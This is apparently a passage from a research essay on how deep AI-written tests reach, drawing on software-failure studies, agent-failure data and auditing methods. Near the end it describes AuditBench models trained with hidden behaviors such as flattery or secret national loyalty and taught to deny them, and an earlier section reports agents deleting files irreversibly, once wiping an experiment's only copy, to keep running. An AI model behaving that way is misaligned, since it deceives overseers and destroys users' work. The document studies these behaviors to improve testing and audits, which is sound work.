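A coverage target can also lead to deeper tests once the lines reachable in a few steps are covered. YATE covered more branches when its prompts identified the ones still uncovered, and some of those may have needed several steps. The target doesn't help when reaching a deep state, such as the second refund, runs no new code. TestGen-LLM's last filter would discard a test of that refund because it adds no coverage, even if the shop's code no longer had the fault.

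A direct experiment would keep the model and budget the same and change only the target. One group of runs would get credit for covering new lines, and the other for reaching new states or detecting mutants that take two refunds to expose. If the second group produced deeper tests, the line target had been keeping the model's tests shallow.

### Limits on how much the model may write

A generator limited to 100 steps in total can write 20 tests of five steps or five tests of 20 steps. A pipeline that caps tokens or turns and rewards the number of tests therefore favors short tests. Audits of AI models have similar turn limits, as described earlier.

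A model's answers may also tend toward a usual size, even without a strict limit. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) asked models to test 393 Java classes containing 3,657 methods. They requested either all the tests a class needed or tests for one method at a time, and showed the model the full class in both cases. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini.

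| | One class at a time | One method at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 3,232 | 12,158 |
| Tests that passed | 1,633 | 6,492 |
| Requests to the model | 1,510 | 11,718 |
| Line coverage | 33.5% | 50.0% |
| Branch coverage | 21.1% | 35.3% |
| Mutation score | 22.1% | 33.8% |

When given a whole class and asked for complete coverage, the model wrote about eight tests, fewer than one per method. Asking about each method separately produced nearly four times as many. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 showed the same pattern. All three models were fairly old when the study appeared in January 2026, so newer ones may write more tests at once.

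This result could encourage developers to choose a prompt that favors isolated tests. A request to cover the refund method is met once every line of that method has run, which takes one refund. A request to cover the whole shop gives more reason to combine payments, returns and refunds in one test. In the study, class prompts led the model to exercise code outside individual methods. Combining the tests from both kinds of prompt raised line coverage to 53.7 percent, so the class prompts reached some lines that the method prompts missed. In one project, Windward, each set covered about 37 percent of lines and the two together covered 44.7 percent.

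The study doesn't show that prompting for one method at a time produces shallower tests. The model still saw the whole class and could write tests that called other methods first, and nobody counted the steps. The higher coverage doesn't show that isolated tests are better either, because prompting by method used nearly eight times as many requests. A fair comparison would give both prompts the same number of requests and tests, then count the steps in each test and the methods it calls.

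Failed tests also contributed to the gap. When YATE repaired the tests from both kinds of prompt, the difference in coverage between them was no longer statistically significant. Another strategy was to ask about whole classes first and then only about methods with uncovered branches. This covered 52.3 percent of lines with about 20 percent fewer requests than using both kinds of prompt in full. It still wouldn't prompt the model to test the second refund if testing the first had already covered every branch.

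Researchers could check whether output limits make tests shallow by raising the limit or asking the model to continue after its first answer. If the model only adds more short tests, lack of space wasn't the main reason.

### One model in two pipelines

Coding agents and older test generators can produce different tests even when both use language models. *Hamster* (Pan, Stennett and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.7 million tests written by developers. According to Milanese and colleagues' summary, these tests often involve several classes and methods, while tests generated by EvoSuite, a search program, and ASTER, which uses a language model, are simpler and target a single method. In Milanese and colleagues' own study, the agents' tests were no narrower in this way than people's.

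AI authorship alone therefore can't explain the narrow tests. The agents can run a test, read the error and try again, and they follow instructions from developers. They also use newer models than ASTER did, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the pipeline.

When a programmer's 20-step test fails, they can fix it before anyone else sees it. Comparing the human-written tests in a finished project with AI-written tests that passed an automatic filter therefore means comparing repaired drafts with unrepaired ones.

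A better experiment would collect first drafts from the model and from programmers, with the same instructions and the same information about the program, and put both sets through the same filter. If both sets averaged 9.0 steps before the filter and 6.7 after it, the filter would be responsible. If the model's drafts averaged five steps and the programmers' nine before any filtering, the difference would come from who wrote the tests. Running the same model with and without a chance to repair its tests would show how much of its disadvantage a better pipeline could remove.

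## Whether the failures that matter lie deep

Shallow tests do harm only if they miss failures that matter. The worry about AI-written tests is a short argument:

1. Important failures lie in deep states.
2. AI-written tests seldom reach deep states.
3. A system can therefore pass its AI-written tests and still fail badly in use.

The evidence on which states AI-written tests reach is mixed. Where important failures lie is a separate question, and most data on it come from ordinary software and predate today's language models.

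### Most known failures need only a few events

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, examined 198 user-reported failures in five systems that store or process data across many machines. For each failure, they worked out the smallest number of input events needed to trigger it. An event could be a database write, a configuration change or a machine crash.

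| Events needed | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 5% |
| More than 4 | 5% |

Three events were enough to trigger 90 percent of the failures. Sequences that short are few enough to test. With 30 kinds of event, there are 27,000 sequences of three, compared with about 22 billion of seven. Testers have to try different orders, because order mattered in 88 percent of the failures that needed several events.

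A unit test could reproduce 77 percent of the failures. In one case, the database HBase lost data after a server dropped off the network and came back while another machine was recovering its records. The test for this failure starts a small simulated cluster, begins the recovery, makes the server open a new log, writes some data, hands the server's work to a replacement and counts the writes that survived.

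Researchers studying other software also found small numbers, although they counted different things. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions must hold at once to cause a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when someone sets the power to "High" and the time to 20 minutes, the count is two. They analyzed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier results for medical devices, a browser and a web server. No failure needed more than about six conditions, and most needed one or two.

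*Concurrency Testing Using Controlled Schedulers* (Thomson, Donaldson and Betts, 2015) collected 49 faulty multithreaded programs and counted *preemptions*, where the scheduler interrupts a thread that could have kept running. Of these programs, 44 needed at most two preemptions to fail, one needed three, and another reportedly needs five.

Software designers have a similar rule of thumb, the *small-scope hypothesis*, which holds that a small example can demonstrate most faults. Jackson explains it in *Alloy*, an article about a tool for checking designs. The user sets a limit, such as five servers, five messages and five of everything else, and the tool searches every case within that limit for a counterexample.

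### A short trigger can follow a long preparation

A failure that needs only a few events can still be many steps from the starting state, because one of those events may happen only after many steps. Yuan and colleagues count it as one event when HBase splits a table that has grown past a certain size. If the limit is a million rows and each write adds one row, the split is about a million steps from an empty table.

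In a shorter article on the same study, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2015) report that 38 percent of the failures needed events that typically occur only on long-running systems. If steps are counted from system startup, more than a third of the failures could therefore lie in deep states, even though nearly all of them have a short trigger.

The other measures leave out the preparation too. The small-scope hypothesis limits the number of objects. The double refund in the online shop involves only one order and two items, but it takes seven steps. A count of preemptions, like bug depth, excludes everything the threads did beforehand. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. One of their examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost because its horizontal velocity exceeded that of its predecessor, a single condition that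 a rocket meets only in flight.

Testers can often shorten the preparation. Yuan and colleagues suggest forcing HBase to split a table during a test instead of waiting for the table to grow. Testers can also lower a limit. Filling a stack with room for 100 items takes 100 steps, but only three if the tester reduces its capacity to three. The shortcut fails when the fault depends on the real size, as with a counter that overflows after two billion events.

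### Failures that nobody has explained

Researchers can count the events behind a failure only if somebody noticed it and worked out the cause. Yuan and colleagues sampled reports that developers had confirmed and resolved. In the medical device study that Kuhn and colleagues cite, only 109 of 342 recalls had enough information to count the conditions. Jackson's evidence for the small-scope hypothesis is that a small limit would have been enough to find all the faults already discovered.

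This could greatly distort the results. Suppose a program has the same number of faults needing one event, two events, and so on up to ten, and each additional event halves the chance that somebody finds and explains the fault. Then only 30 percent of all the faults need three events or fewer, but 88 percent of the explained ones do. That is close to the 90 percent in the real study, so the study's result is consistent with there being many deep faults that people seldom explain.

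The multithreading study has further biases. Thomson and colleagues took most of their programs from earlier evaluations of testing tools. In 18 of the 49, choosing threads at random exposed the fault half the time, and the researchers question whether programs with faults this easy to find represent real faults. They also had to leave out eight programs that were hard to control, for example because the programs communicate over a network, as long-running servers normally do.

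The study also has a bias in the opposite direction. The five data systems were thoroughly tested before users ran them, which presumably removed many faults that a single event could trigger. AI-written tests often check new, untested code, so the faults in that code may be shallower than those in the study.

*Model checking* can avoid some of these biases because it tries every possible sequence of steps in a simplified description of a system, so it doesn't depend on luck or insight. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes its use on DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centers. The model checker found a fault that could lose data, and the shortest sequence leading to it had 35 steps. The design had already passed reviews and extensive testing, including simulated network failures. The engineer responsible was convinced that more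 of this work would not have found the fault.

Amazon's example shows that serious faults can lie many steps deep and escape good conventional tests. It is little help in estimating how many such faults there are, since Amazon's engineers probably chose it because it was striking. To estimate the number, researchers could sample failure reports that developers never resolved, put the same effort into explaining each one, and check whether the causes need more events than those of the resolved reports.

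### Rare failures and costly failures

A failure that requires an unlikely sequence of events can still be frequent in a large system. Amazon's storage service was handling 1.1 million requests per second when the company's engineers wrote their article. At that rate, something that goes wrong for one request in a trillion would happen about every ten and a half days.

Deep failures could also matter more because they do more damage, but the known disasters don't show a clear link between depth and damage. Kuhn and colleagues mention that Mars Pathfinder failed after a complex series of events, whereas a single zero in a database field disabled the warship USS Yorktown.

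The data systems provide better evidence. Yuan and colleagues classified 48 of the 198 failures as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access or data. In 92 percent of these, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught 58 percent of the catastrophic failures, and another 34 percent involved complex faults in that code.

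Some of these handlers run only after a rare chain of events. In one HBase failure, a server had to crash at a particular moment while taking over some data. The crash caused an unusual exception, and its handler shut down the whole cluster. Any test that makes the exception occur will expose the fault, so a tester doesn't have to recreate the crash. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend working backward from each error handler to a test that runs it.

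In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the handler ignored the error or only logged it. Shi and colleagues created almost the same fault by emptying exception handlers, and AI-written tests detected only about one in ten of these changes. For systems like these, AI-written tests' neglect of error handling may be more dangerous than their lack of depth.

### AI agents that work for many steps

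Unlike in a database, everything an AI agent has read and done can affect its next action. Until recently, though, most agents took few steps before a person intervened. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a survey in which 68 percent of deployed agents ran for fewer than ten steps before requiring human intervention, and 47 percent ran for fewer than five. Coding sessions can be much longer. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 6,000 sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session, although a developer may have intervened several times during each.

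No one seems to have counted deployed agents' failures by number of steps. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure at three stages of use, but not by number of steps. The available data by step come from benchmark tasks.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,518 runs of up to 200 steps, with a label for every step in the software engineering and computer use runs.

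| Chance that the next step is wrong | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| After a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| After a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

If the chance of a mistake after a correct step were the same throughout a run, half of all runs would contain a mistake by step 23 in software engineering and by step 13 in computer use. The first mistakes in the study were spread over a wide range of steps, which suggests that many agent failures are scattered and not especially deep. But in about 43 percent of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. A short test is more likely to miss these failures.

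A mistake can also happen early and become visible late. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to their origin. In the larger of their two collections, the typical fault appeared 18 percent of the way through the run. The median delay before the failure became visible was 5.5 steps, and the longest was 126. Wang, Wen and colleagues report that *Failure as a Process* (2026) found the same pattern in 1,794 runs by coding agents.

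The failures may originate a little later than this suggests. Wang and colleagues had a language model label the runs and told it to record the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, an instruction that favors early steps. Automatic labels are also less reliable for long runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 percentage points lower for the longest quarter of runs.

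The delay affects how long a test should be. Suppose a tester can run 300 steps in total, each step has a 3 percent chance of containing the first mistake, and the mistake becomes visible six steps later.

| Steps per test | Number of tests | Tests that reveal a mistake, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 15 | 5.2 |
| 30 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.0 |

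The shortest tests end before any mistake becomes visible, and most steps in the longest tests come after the mistake has happened. If the tester checked the agent's work after every step, five-step tests would do best, revealing about 8.5 mistakes. But if a failure can happen only after step 50, tests of 30 steps or fewer can't reveal it.

Some of the most harmful behavior comes late in long runs. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three quarters of them irreversible. Many happened late, when the agent deleted files or freed other resources to keep going. One agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. A tester might reproduce this in a few steps by filling the disk before the agent starts. That would work if the shortage alone causes the behavior, but not if the behavior also depends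 on a long history of work.

### What tests of old corner cases miss

A tester who focuses on complicated failures can miss simple ones, as happened with the reduced tests for a NASA file system described earlier. Groce, Alipour and colleagues also measured how well reduced tests find new faults in Mozilla's JavaScript engine (*Cause Reduction for Quick Testing*, 2014).

Researchers generated 13,323 random tests for a December 2006 version of the software and made two sets of shortened tests. The first contained 1,019 failing tests, each cut down to the parts needed to make it fail. The second contained all 13,323 tests, each cut down to the parts needed to run the same statements as the original. They ran every set on later versions and estimated how many distinct faults each set found.

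| Version from | Original tests | Cut down to an old failure | Cut down to the same statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2007 | 20 | 7 | 36 |
| April 2007 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| October 2007 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| March 2011 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The tests built around old failures found fewer faults than the original tests on every later version. They were still efficient, because they ran in less than three minutes, compared with one to five hours for the original tests. The study shows the risk of choosing tests only for the failures they once caught, though it didn't measure depth.

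Deep tests also check some of the shallow states they pass through. In the online shop, a test of the double refund would fail if the shop stopped accepting valid cards, but it doesn't cover declined cards. If the test mocks the order's history, it skips the payment.

### How to divide the effort

The evidence supports spending most testing effort on short sequences of actions that start from many different states. The shop has six possible actions, so there are 279,936 sequences of seven actions from the start. If the tester can begin at any of the twelve states, there are only 2,592 sequences of three actions. These include the double refund, because a test that starts with the lamp returned needs only to refund it, return the kettle and refund again. The starting states could be copied from real orders to avoid histories that the shop could never produce.

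This approach also suits language models, which make fewer mistakes in short sequences than in long ones. Some of the short tests should trigger each error handler and check what it does, because faulty handlers caused many of the catastrophic failures in the data systems.

Long runs deserve a larger share of the testing effort in systems that accumulate history, such as AI agents and servers that run for months, than in most software. They are the only way to find a failure that takes many steps to set up when nobody knows a shortcut. The Amazon case also supports model checking the design of systems where a fault could permanently destroy data, such as DynamoDB.

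A tester can adjust the split between short and long tests by comparing how much damage the most recent hours of each prevented, though no study supports an exact ratio. Suppose short tests now find a fault that would have cost $1,000 once every five hours, and long tests find one that would have cost $20,000 once every fifty hours. Short tests then prevent an average of $200 of damage per hour and long tests prevent $400, so the tester should move some time to long tests.

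## How to measure the depth of a set of tests

A *depth profile* gives the share of states that a set of tests visits, or the share of failures it finds, at each depth. Computing one requires a log of what each test did and a map of the system. A short program can draw the whole map for a system as small as the online order, but testers have to estimate parts of it for larger systems.

### From logs to a profile

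1. Decide what a state includes and what counts as one step before looking at any tests, because a later choice could favor one author. For the shop, a state might record payment, shipping, returns and refunds, and a step might be one request to the server. A helper function that sends three requests then counts as three steps.
2. Map the states. If there are too many to list, run every author's tests, log the state after each step, and merge the logs into one graph.
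3. Remove needless steps from each test, for example by delta debugging, and add any shorter routes to the graph.
4. Find each state's shortest distance from the ordinary start, and count how many states each set of tests visits at each depth.

Depth has to be measured on one graph that merges the tests from all authors. Suppose a language model's test reaches a paid order in nine steps because it keeps viewing the order, and a programmer's test gets there in two. In the merged graph, both tests reach depth 2. With separate graphs, the language model's test would look deeper because of its wasted steps. The merged depths are still upper limits on the true depths, because there may be a shorter route that nobody tried.

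Here is an invented system with 100 states beyond the start.

| Depth | States | AI tests visit | Random tests visit | Human tests visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 (100%) | 4 (100%) | 3 (75%) |
| 2 | 12 | 9 (75%) | 8 (67%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 30 | 6 (20%) | 3 (10%) | 8 (27%) |
| 4 | 54 | 1 (2%) | 0 (0%) | 4 (7%) |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 15 | 22 |
| Mean depth | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The AI tests are deeper than the random ones and shallower than the human ones. States at depth 3 or 4 make up 35 percent of what the AI tests visit, compared with 20 percent for the random tests and 55 percent for the human tests. Comparing only the total number of states visited would miss most of this, since the AI and human tests visit nearly the same number.

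However, one set of tests per author is not enough to draw a conclusion. At depth 4, the AI tests visit one state and the human tests visit four. If a coin flip decided which author made each of these five visits, a split at least this uneven would happen three times in eight. Researchers should therefore have each author write many sets of tests and check how much the profile varies between sets.

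The AI tests look much shallower than a uniform random draw. Twenty states picked at random from the 100 would include, on average, 0.8 at depth 1, 2.4 at depth 2, 6 at depth 3 and 10.8 at depth 4. The AI tests visit seven states at the two deepest levels, compared with an average of 16.8 for the random draw.

This baseline is hard to match because a test has to pass through shallower states to reach a deep one. Suppose a tester takes every test straight to depth 4, and the first four tests each begin with a different one of the four possible first steps. These tests visit four states at each depth, or 16 in all. A fifth test that shares only its first step with an earlier one adds three states, and a sixth that differs from an earlier one only in its last step adds one. Although every test went as deep as possible, only six of the 20 visited states are at depth 4. To match the uniform draw,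 nearly all the tests would have to begin with the same step, or move from one deep state to another.

### States that no test has visited

In a large system, nobody knows how many states are missing from the map. Fuzzing researchers estimate the number from how many states the tests have visited only once. If there are many such states, there are probably many others that no test has visited.

The *Good-Turing estimate* turns this idea into a number. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, it goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. If $n$ tests have visited $f_1$ states exactly once each, the chance that the next test finds something new is roughly

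$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this to a fuzzer testing an image library, with paths through the program in place of states. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, so about one input in 142,000 should reveal a new path. After another 12 hours, the estimate had fallen to one in 1.3 million.

This also puts an upper limit on the *residual risk*, the chance that the next input reveals a fault when none has so far. An input that reveals a new fault normally does something new, so the risk is normally no higher than the chance of a discovery. The double refund would be an exception if the tester counted only lines of code, because it runs no new lines.

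A related formula estimates how many paths remain undiscovered. If $f_2$ paths have been taken exactly twice, the number remaining is about $f_1^2 / 2f_2$. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths and $f_2$ was 70, so the formula gives about 1,430 undiscovered paths. This was too high, since a week into the run the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408.

Long tests can distort the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose one of 50 tests runs for 20 steps and passes through 15 states that no other test visits, while the other 49 tests visit only states they share. The estimate is 15/50, or 30 percent, even though only one test found anything unusual. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) avoids this by counting the tests that visit a state no other test visits, which gives 1/50, or 2 percent. Lee and Böhme checked the method on real programs,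 including the font library FreeType. After 24 hours of fuzzing FreeType, 425 pieces of code had each run in exactly one test, and these pieces were spread over 59 tests. They then ran as many tests again as in the first 24 hours, and 58 of the additional tests reached new code.

Both methods assume each test is an independent draw from the same generator. A language model that writes 50 tests in one conversation can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them, so researchers should request each test in a new conversation. Generators that learn from their results are harder to handle. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimates are far too low for fuzzers that build on earlier discoveries, because the chance of finding a given fault rises as the fuzzer learns. Coding agents that revise their tests after running them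 could cause the same problem.

None of these methods can detect what a generator would never try. Böhme notes that the estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer is able to produce. Suppose a language model always has the customer return both items before asking for a refund. After 1,000 tests, it has visited many times every state it will ever reach, so the estimated chance of finding a new state is close to zero even though the double refund is still untested.

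Comparing tests from two authors can reveal some of these gaps, but it can also mislead. Ecologists estimate a population by catching two samples of animals and counting how many appear in both. In the invented system, the AI tests visit 20 states and the human tests visit 22. If ten states appear in both sets, this method estimates a total of 20 × 22 / 10 = 44 states, less than half the real number. The estimate is low because both authors favor shallow states, so their tests overlap more than two random samples would. Estimating each depth separately would help, but the two sets would probably share no states at depth 4, so the formula would give no estimate there.

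Researchers can measure an estimate's error only if they know the right answer. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) therefore proposes checking estimators on artificial programs whose reachable code is known in advance.

### Existing experiments with planted faults

Researchers can also use artificial programs to check directly whether a generator misses deep faults. They plant a fault at a known depth, have each generator write tests, and see which tests catch it.

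Felici, Pozzi and Furia (2022) used a similar design in *HyperPUT*. Their tool generates programs that each have one fault behind a chosen number of nested conditions and loops. They gave each of three bug-finding tools an hour per program. None of the three was based on a language model.

| Conditions and loops around the fault | Programs | Faults that at least one tool found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% |
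| 2 | 45 | 100% |
| 2 to 10 | 200 | 59% |
| 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0% |

The drop is steep, but rarity changes along with depth. Many of the conditions require an input to equal a particular number from 0 to 255. For a tester who guesses within that range, each such condition adds 8 bits of rarity, so ten of them add 80. A loop that always runs to its end adds depth but no rarity, so the same tool could use such loops to separate the two. The faults are also deep only within a single run of the program, which counts as one step if a step is an event such as a payment.

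*Fuzzle* (Lee, Kim and Cha, 2022) shows how much rarity matters by itself. The tool turns a maze into a program in which every cell is a function and the fault is at the exit. The widely used fuzzer AFL found the fault in nearly every run when the maze had 20 by 20 cells, and never when it had 40 by 40. The researchers then kept the maze at 30 by 30 cells, so the exit was no further away, and changed a quarter of the ordinary checks along the way to require an exact value. AFL's success rate fell from 64 percent to zero, and that of its successor AFL++ fell from 100 to 16 percent.

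*TEPHRA Principled Discovery of Fuzzer Limitations* takes a similar approach on a larger scale, comparing 31 fuzzing systems on artificial programs with chosen obstacles. *Magma* (2020) collects real faults instead, and argues that the faults in a good collection should vary in depth, in the number of paths that lead to them, and in the share of paths that trigger them.

### An experiment that would answer the question

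The experiment needs tests from four sources: a language model, programmers, a random generator and a search program such as EvoSuite. Each source receives the same specification and the same working program. The researchers then run the tests on copies of the program, each with one planted fault, so that finding one fault can't affect finding another. Every fault breaks a rule in the specification, such as "a refund must subtract earlier refunds", so someone who reads the specification carefully can find the fault without relying on luck.

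To hold rarity fixed while depth changes, the researchers can vary the number of choices at each step. If any wrong choice spoils the test, these three designs are equally hard for a random generator:

| Steps to the fault | Choices at each step | Chance that one random test finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 in 4,096 |

The random generator can be used to check the design. If it runs the same number of tests at each depth, it should find the same share of faults at every depth. If it doesn't, something besides depth has changed. A language model may also do better when choosing between two actions than among 16, which could hide an effect of depth, so a second group of programs should have four choices at every step. If the model does worse at greater depth in both groups, neither rarity nor the number of choices can explain the whole drop.

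Each fault should also produce an equally obvious error whenever a test reaches it, so that difficulty stays the same. Researchers can check this with a score from *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), which is the share of tests in a set that don't fail on the faulty program. For this check, all the tests should start just before the fault, so that the score doesn't depend on how hard the fault is to reach.

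The same study separates *triggering* a fault from *detecting* it. A test triggers a fault if it makes the faulty program behave differently from the correct one. It detects the fault if it also passes on the correct program and fails on the faulty one. The experiment should count both, because a test with a bad oracle can trigger a deep fault without detecting it.

Two recent studies show why all test writers, human or AI, need the same information. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), AI-written tests caught 20 of 29 real faults and human-written tests caught 5. But the model received a description of each fault and the change that fixed it, while people had written their tests without either. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) reports that models catch far fewer faults when they write tests from the faulty code than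 from the correct code. In one example, the model treated the faulty behavior as intended and wrote a test that required it.

Equal budgets can mean equal numbers of tests or equal cost, and the experiment should report results for both. With 20 tests per program, a random generator would find a given fault 0.5 percent of the time. But random tests are cheap, so 20 human-written tests might cost as much as 4,096 random ones, which would find the fault 63 percent of the time.

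To separate the test author's effect from the filter's, researchers should keep every draft and plot the share of faults found against depth, separately for the drafts and for the tests that survive filtering. If all the curves fall together as depth increases, deep faults are simply hard to find.

For a rough sample size, suppose both authors find 80 percent of faults at depth 3, while at depth 12 the programmers find 50 percent and the model 30 percent. The model's extra drop is 20 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of faults needed at each depth is about

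$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.8 \cdot 0.2 + 0.8 \cdot 0.2 + 0.5 \cdot 0.5 + 0.3 \cdot 0.7)}{0.2^2} \approx 153$$

This treats every fault as independent, but an author who misses one fault in a program is more likely to miss the others. If each program has five faulty copies and the correlation between them is 0.1, the number of faults needed at each depth rises by 40 percent to about 214, which requires 43 programs. Three depths would require 129 programs and, at an hour per program, about 129 hours of the programmers' time, which is feasible for a research group. A correlation of 0.3 would raise the total to about 204 programs.

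### Planted behaviors in AI models

Researchers already test auditors on models with planted behaviors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to admit the behavior when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model in 16 separate runs with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the hidden behavior at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

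With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. When it could also read transcripts of Petri's conversations with the model, it succeeded in 30.9 percent, but the effect varied greatly between behaviors.

| Hidden behavior | Chat alone | With Petri transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

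Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that Petri helps with behaviors that appear over several turns and that single prompts reveal only sometimes. This result is the closest to a depth effect, but Petri's conversations also differ from the investigator's in subject, because Petri's standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the extra turns.

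To measure depth, researchers would make the same behavior start at different turns, such as 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40. Training a model to count turns could be unreliable. A simpler method is to place a small program between the auditor and two models, one ordinary and one with the planted behavior. The program counts the turns and switches the conversation from the ordinary model to the other at the chosen turn.

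Each auditor also needs the same number of turns after the behavior starts, whenever that is. Otherwise, an auditor with no preference for shallow states would appear to have one. Suppose the behavior appears in 10 percent of replies once it starts, and each run is limited to 30 turns. If it starts after turn 5, it has 25 chances to appear, and the auditor will see it at least once in 93 percent of runs. If it starts after turn 20, it has 10 chances, and the auditor will see it in 65 percent of runs.

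A depth experiment needs models that actually show their planted behavior. Otherwise, researchers might blame an auditor for missing a behavior that never appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behavior in more than half of its replies to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. In a depth experiment, researchers could make the same check by playing a fixed 40-turn conversation to each model.

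### Runs that stop at a turn limit

When an audit stops at turn 30 without a failure, the model might have failed on turn 31 or never. Statisticians call such a run *censored*. Counting the run as safe understates the risk, and leaving it out overstates the risk. *Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, records that the model lasted at least 30 turns.

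The standard method is the *Kaplan-Meier estimate*. At each turn $t_i$ with a failure, it divides the number of runs that fail, $d_i$, by the number still going, $n_i$. The share of runs that last beyond turn $t$ is then

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Suppose ten audits have a limit of 30 turns. One fails on turn 5, two on turn 12 and one on turn 24. The auditor ends three others after turn 8 without seeing a failure, and the last three reach the limit.

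| Turn | Runs still going | Failures | Estimated share without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 90% × 4/6 = 60% |
| 24 | 4 | 1 | 60% × 3/4 = 45% |

The estimated chance of a failure within 30 turns is therefore 55 percent. Dividing four failures by ten runs would give 40 percent, because it treats the three runs that stopped after turn 8 as if they had reached turn 30 without failing.

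The method assumes that the runs that were stopped early would have gone on like the others. This holds if a fixed turn limit ended them, but it may not if the auditor chose when to stop. If the auditor gives up when the target seems especially safe, the remaining runs are riskier than average, and 55 percent is too high.

The same data can help distinguish deep failures from rare ones. A constant risk per turn suggests rare failures, while a risk that is near zero for the first 20 turns and then rises suggests deep ones. In the example, there is one failure in the 89 turns played at positions 1 to 10 (1.1 percent), two in the 44 at positions 11 to 20 (4.5 percent), and one in the 34 at positions 21 to 30 (2.9 percent). With only four failures, these differences in risk per turn could easily be due to chance.

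Extending the curve past the limit requires an assumption about how the risk changes. If the overall rate of four failures in 167 turns continued, 99 percent of runs would fail by turn 200. If the three runs that reached the limit would never fail, the share would stay at 55 percent. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) studied when models start to contradict themselves under repeated challenges. It found that abrupt changes of subject were especially risky, while gradual ones were associated with greater resilience, so a constant rate is a poor default.

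Other recent studies use the same methods with shorter limits. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) recorded the first unsafe reply in conversations of up to ten turns. For the model without the study's safety training, the estimated share of conversations still safe often fell below half. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) followed agents for up to 20 steps and recorded when each first made a claim that ended its run. It also fitted a model with a separate risk for each step, which could show whether failures become more likely later. Another of its measures is the average number of steps before the event, counting only steps up to the limit. For the ten audits above, that average is 21.2 turns.

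### Forecasting rare behavior

A behavior may be too rare to appear in any test but still appear once millions of people use the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk from small samples by measuring the probability that each prompt produces the behavior. This probability can be above zero even if every sampled answer was harmless. The highest probabilities matter most, and the researchers found that they rise predictably as the number of prompts grows.

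Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 typically has a 0.1 percent chance of producing the behavior, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 1 percent chance. The method uses the negative logarithm of the probability, which falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 has about a 5 percent chance and the most dangerous in 100,000 about a 13 percent chance. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample.

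Tests of the method included requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested for such requests, 72 percent of forecasts were that close.

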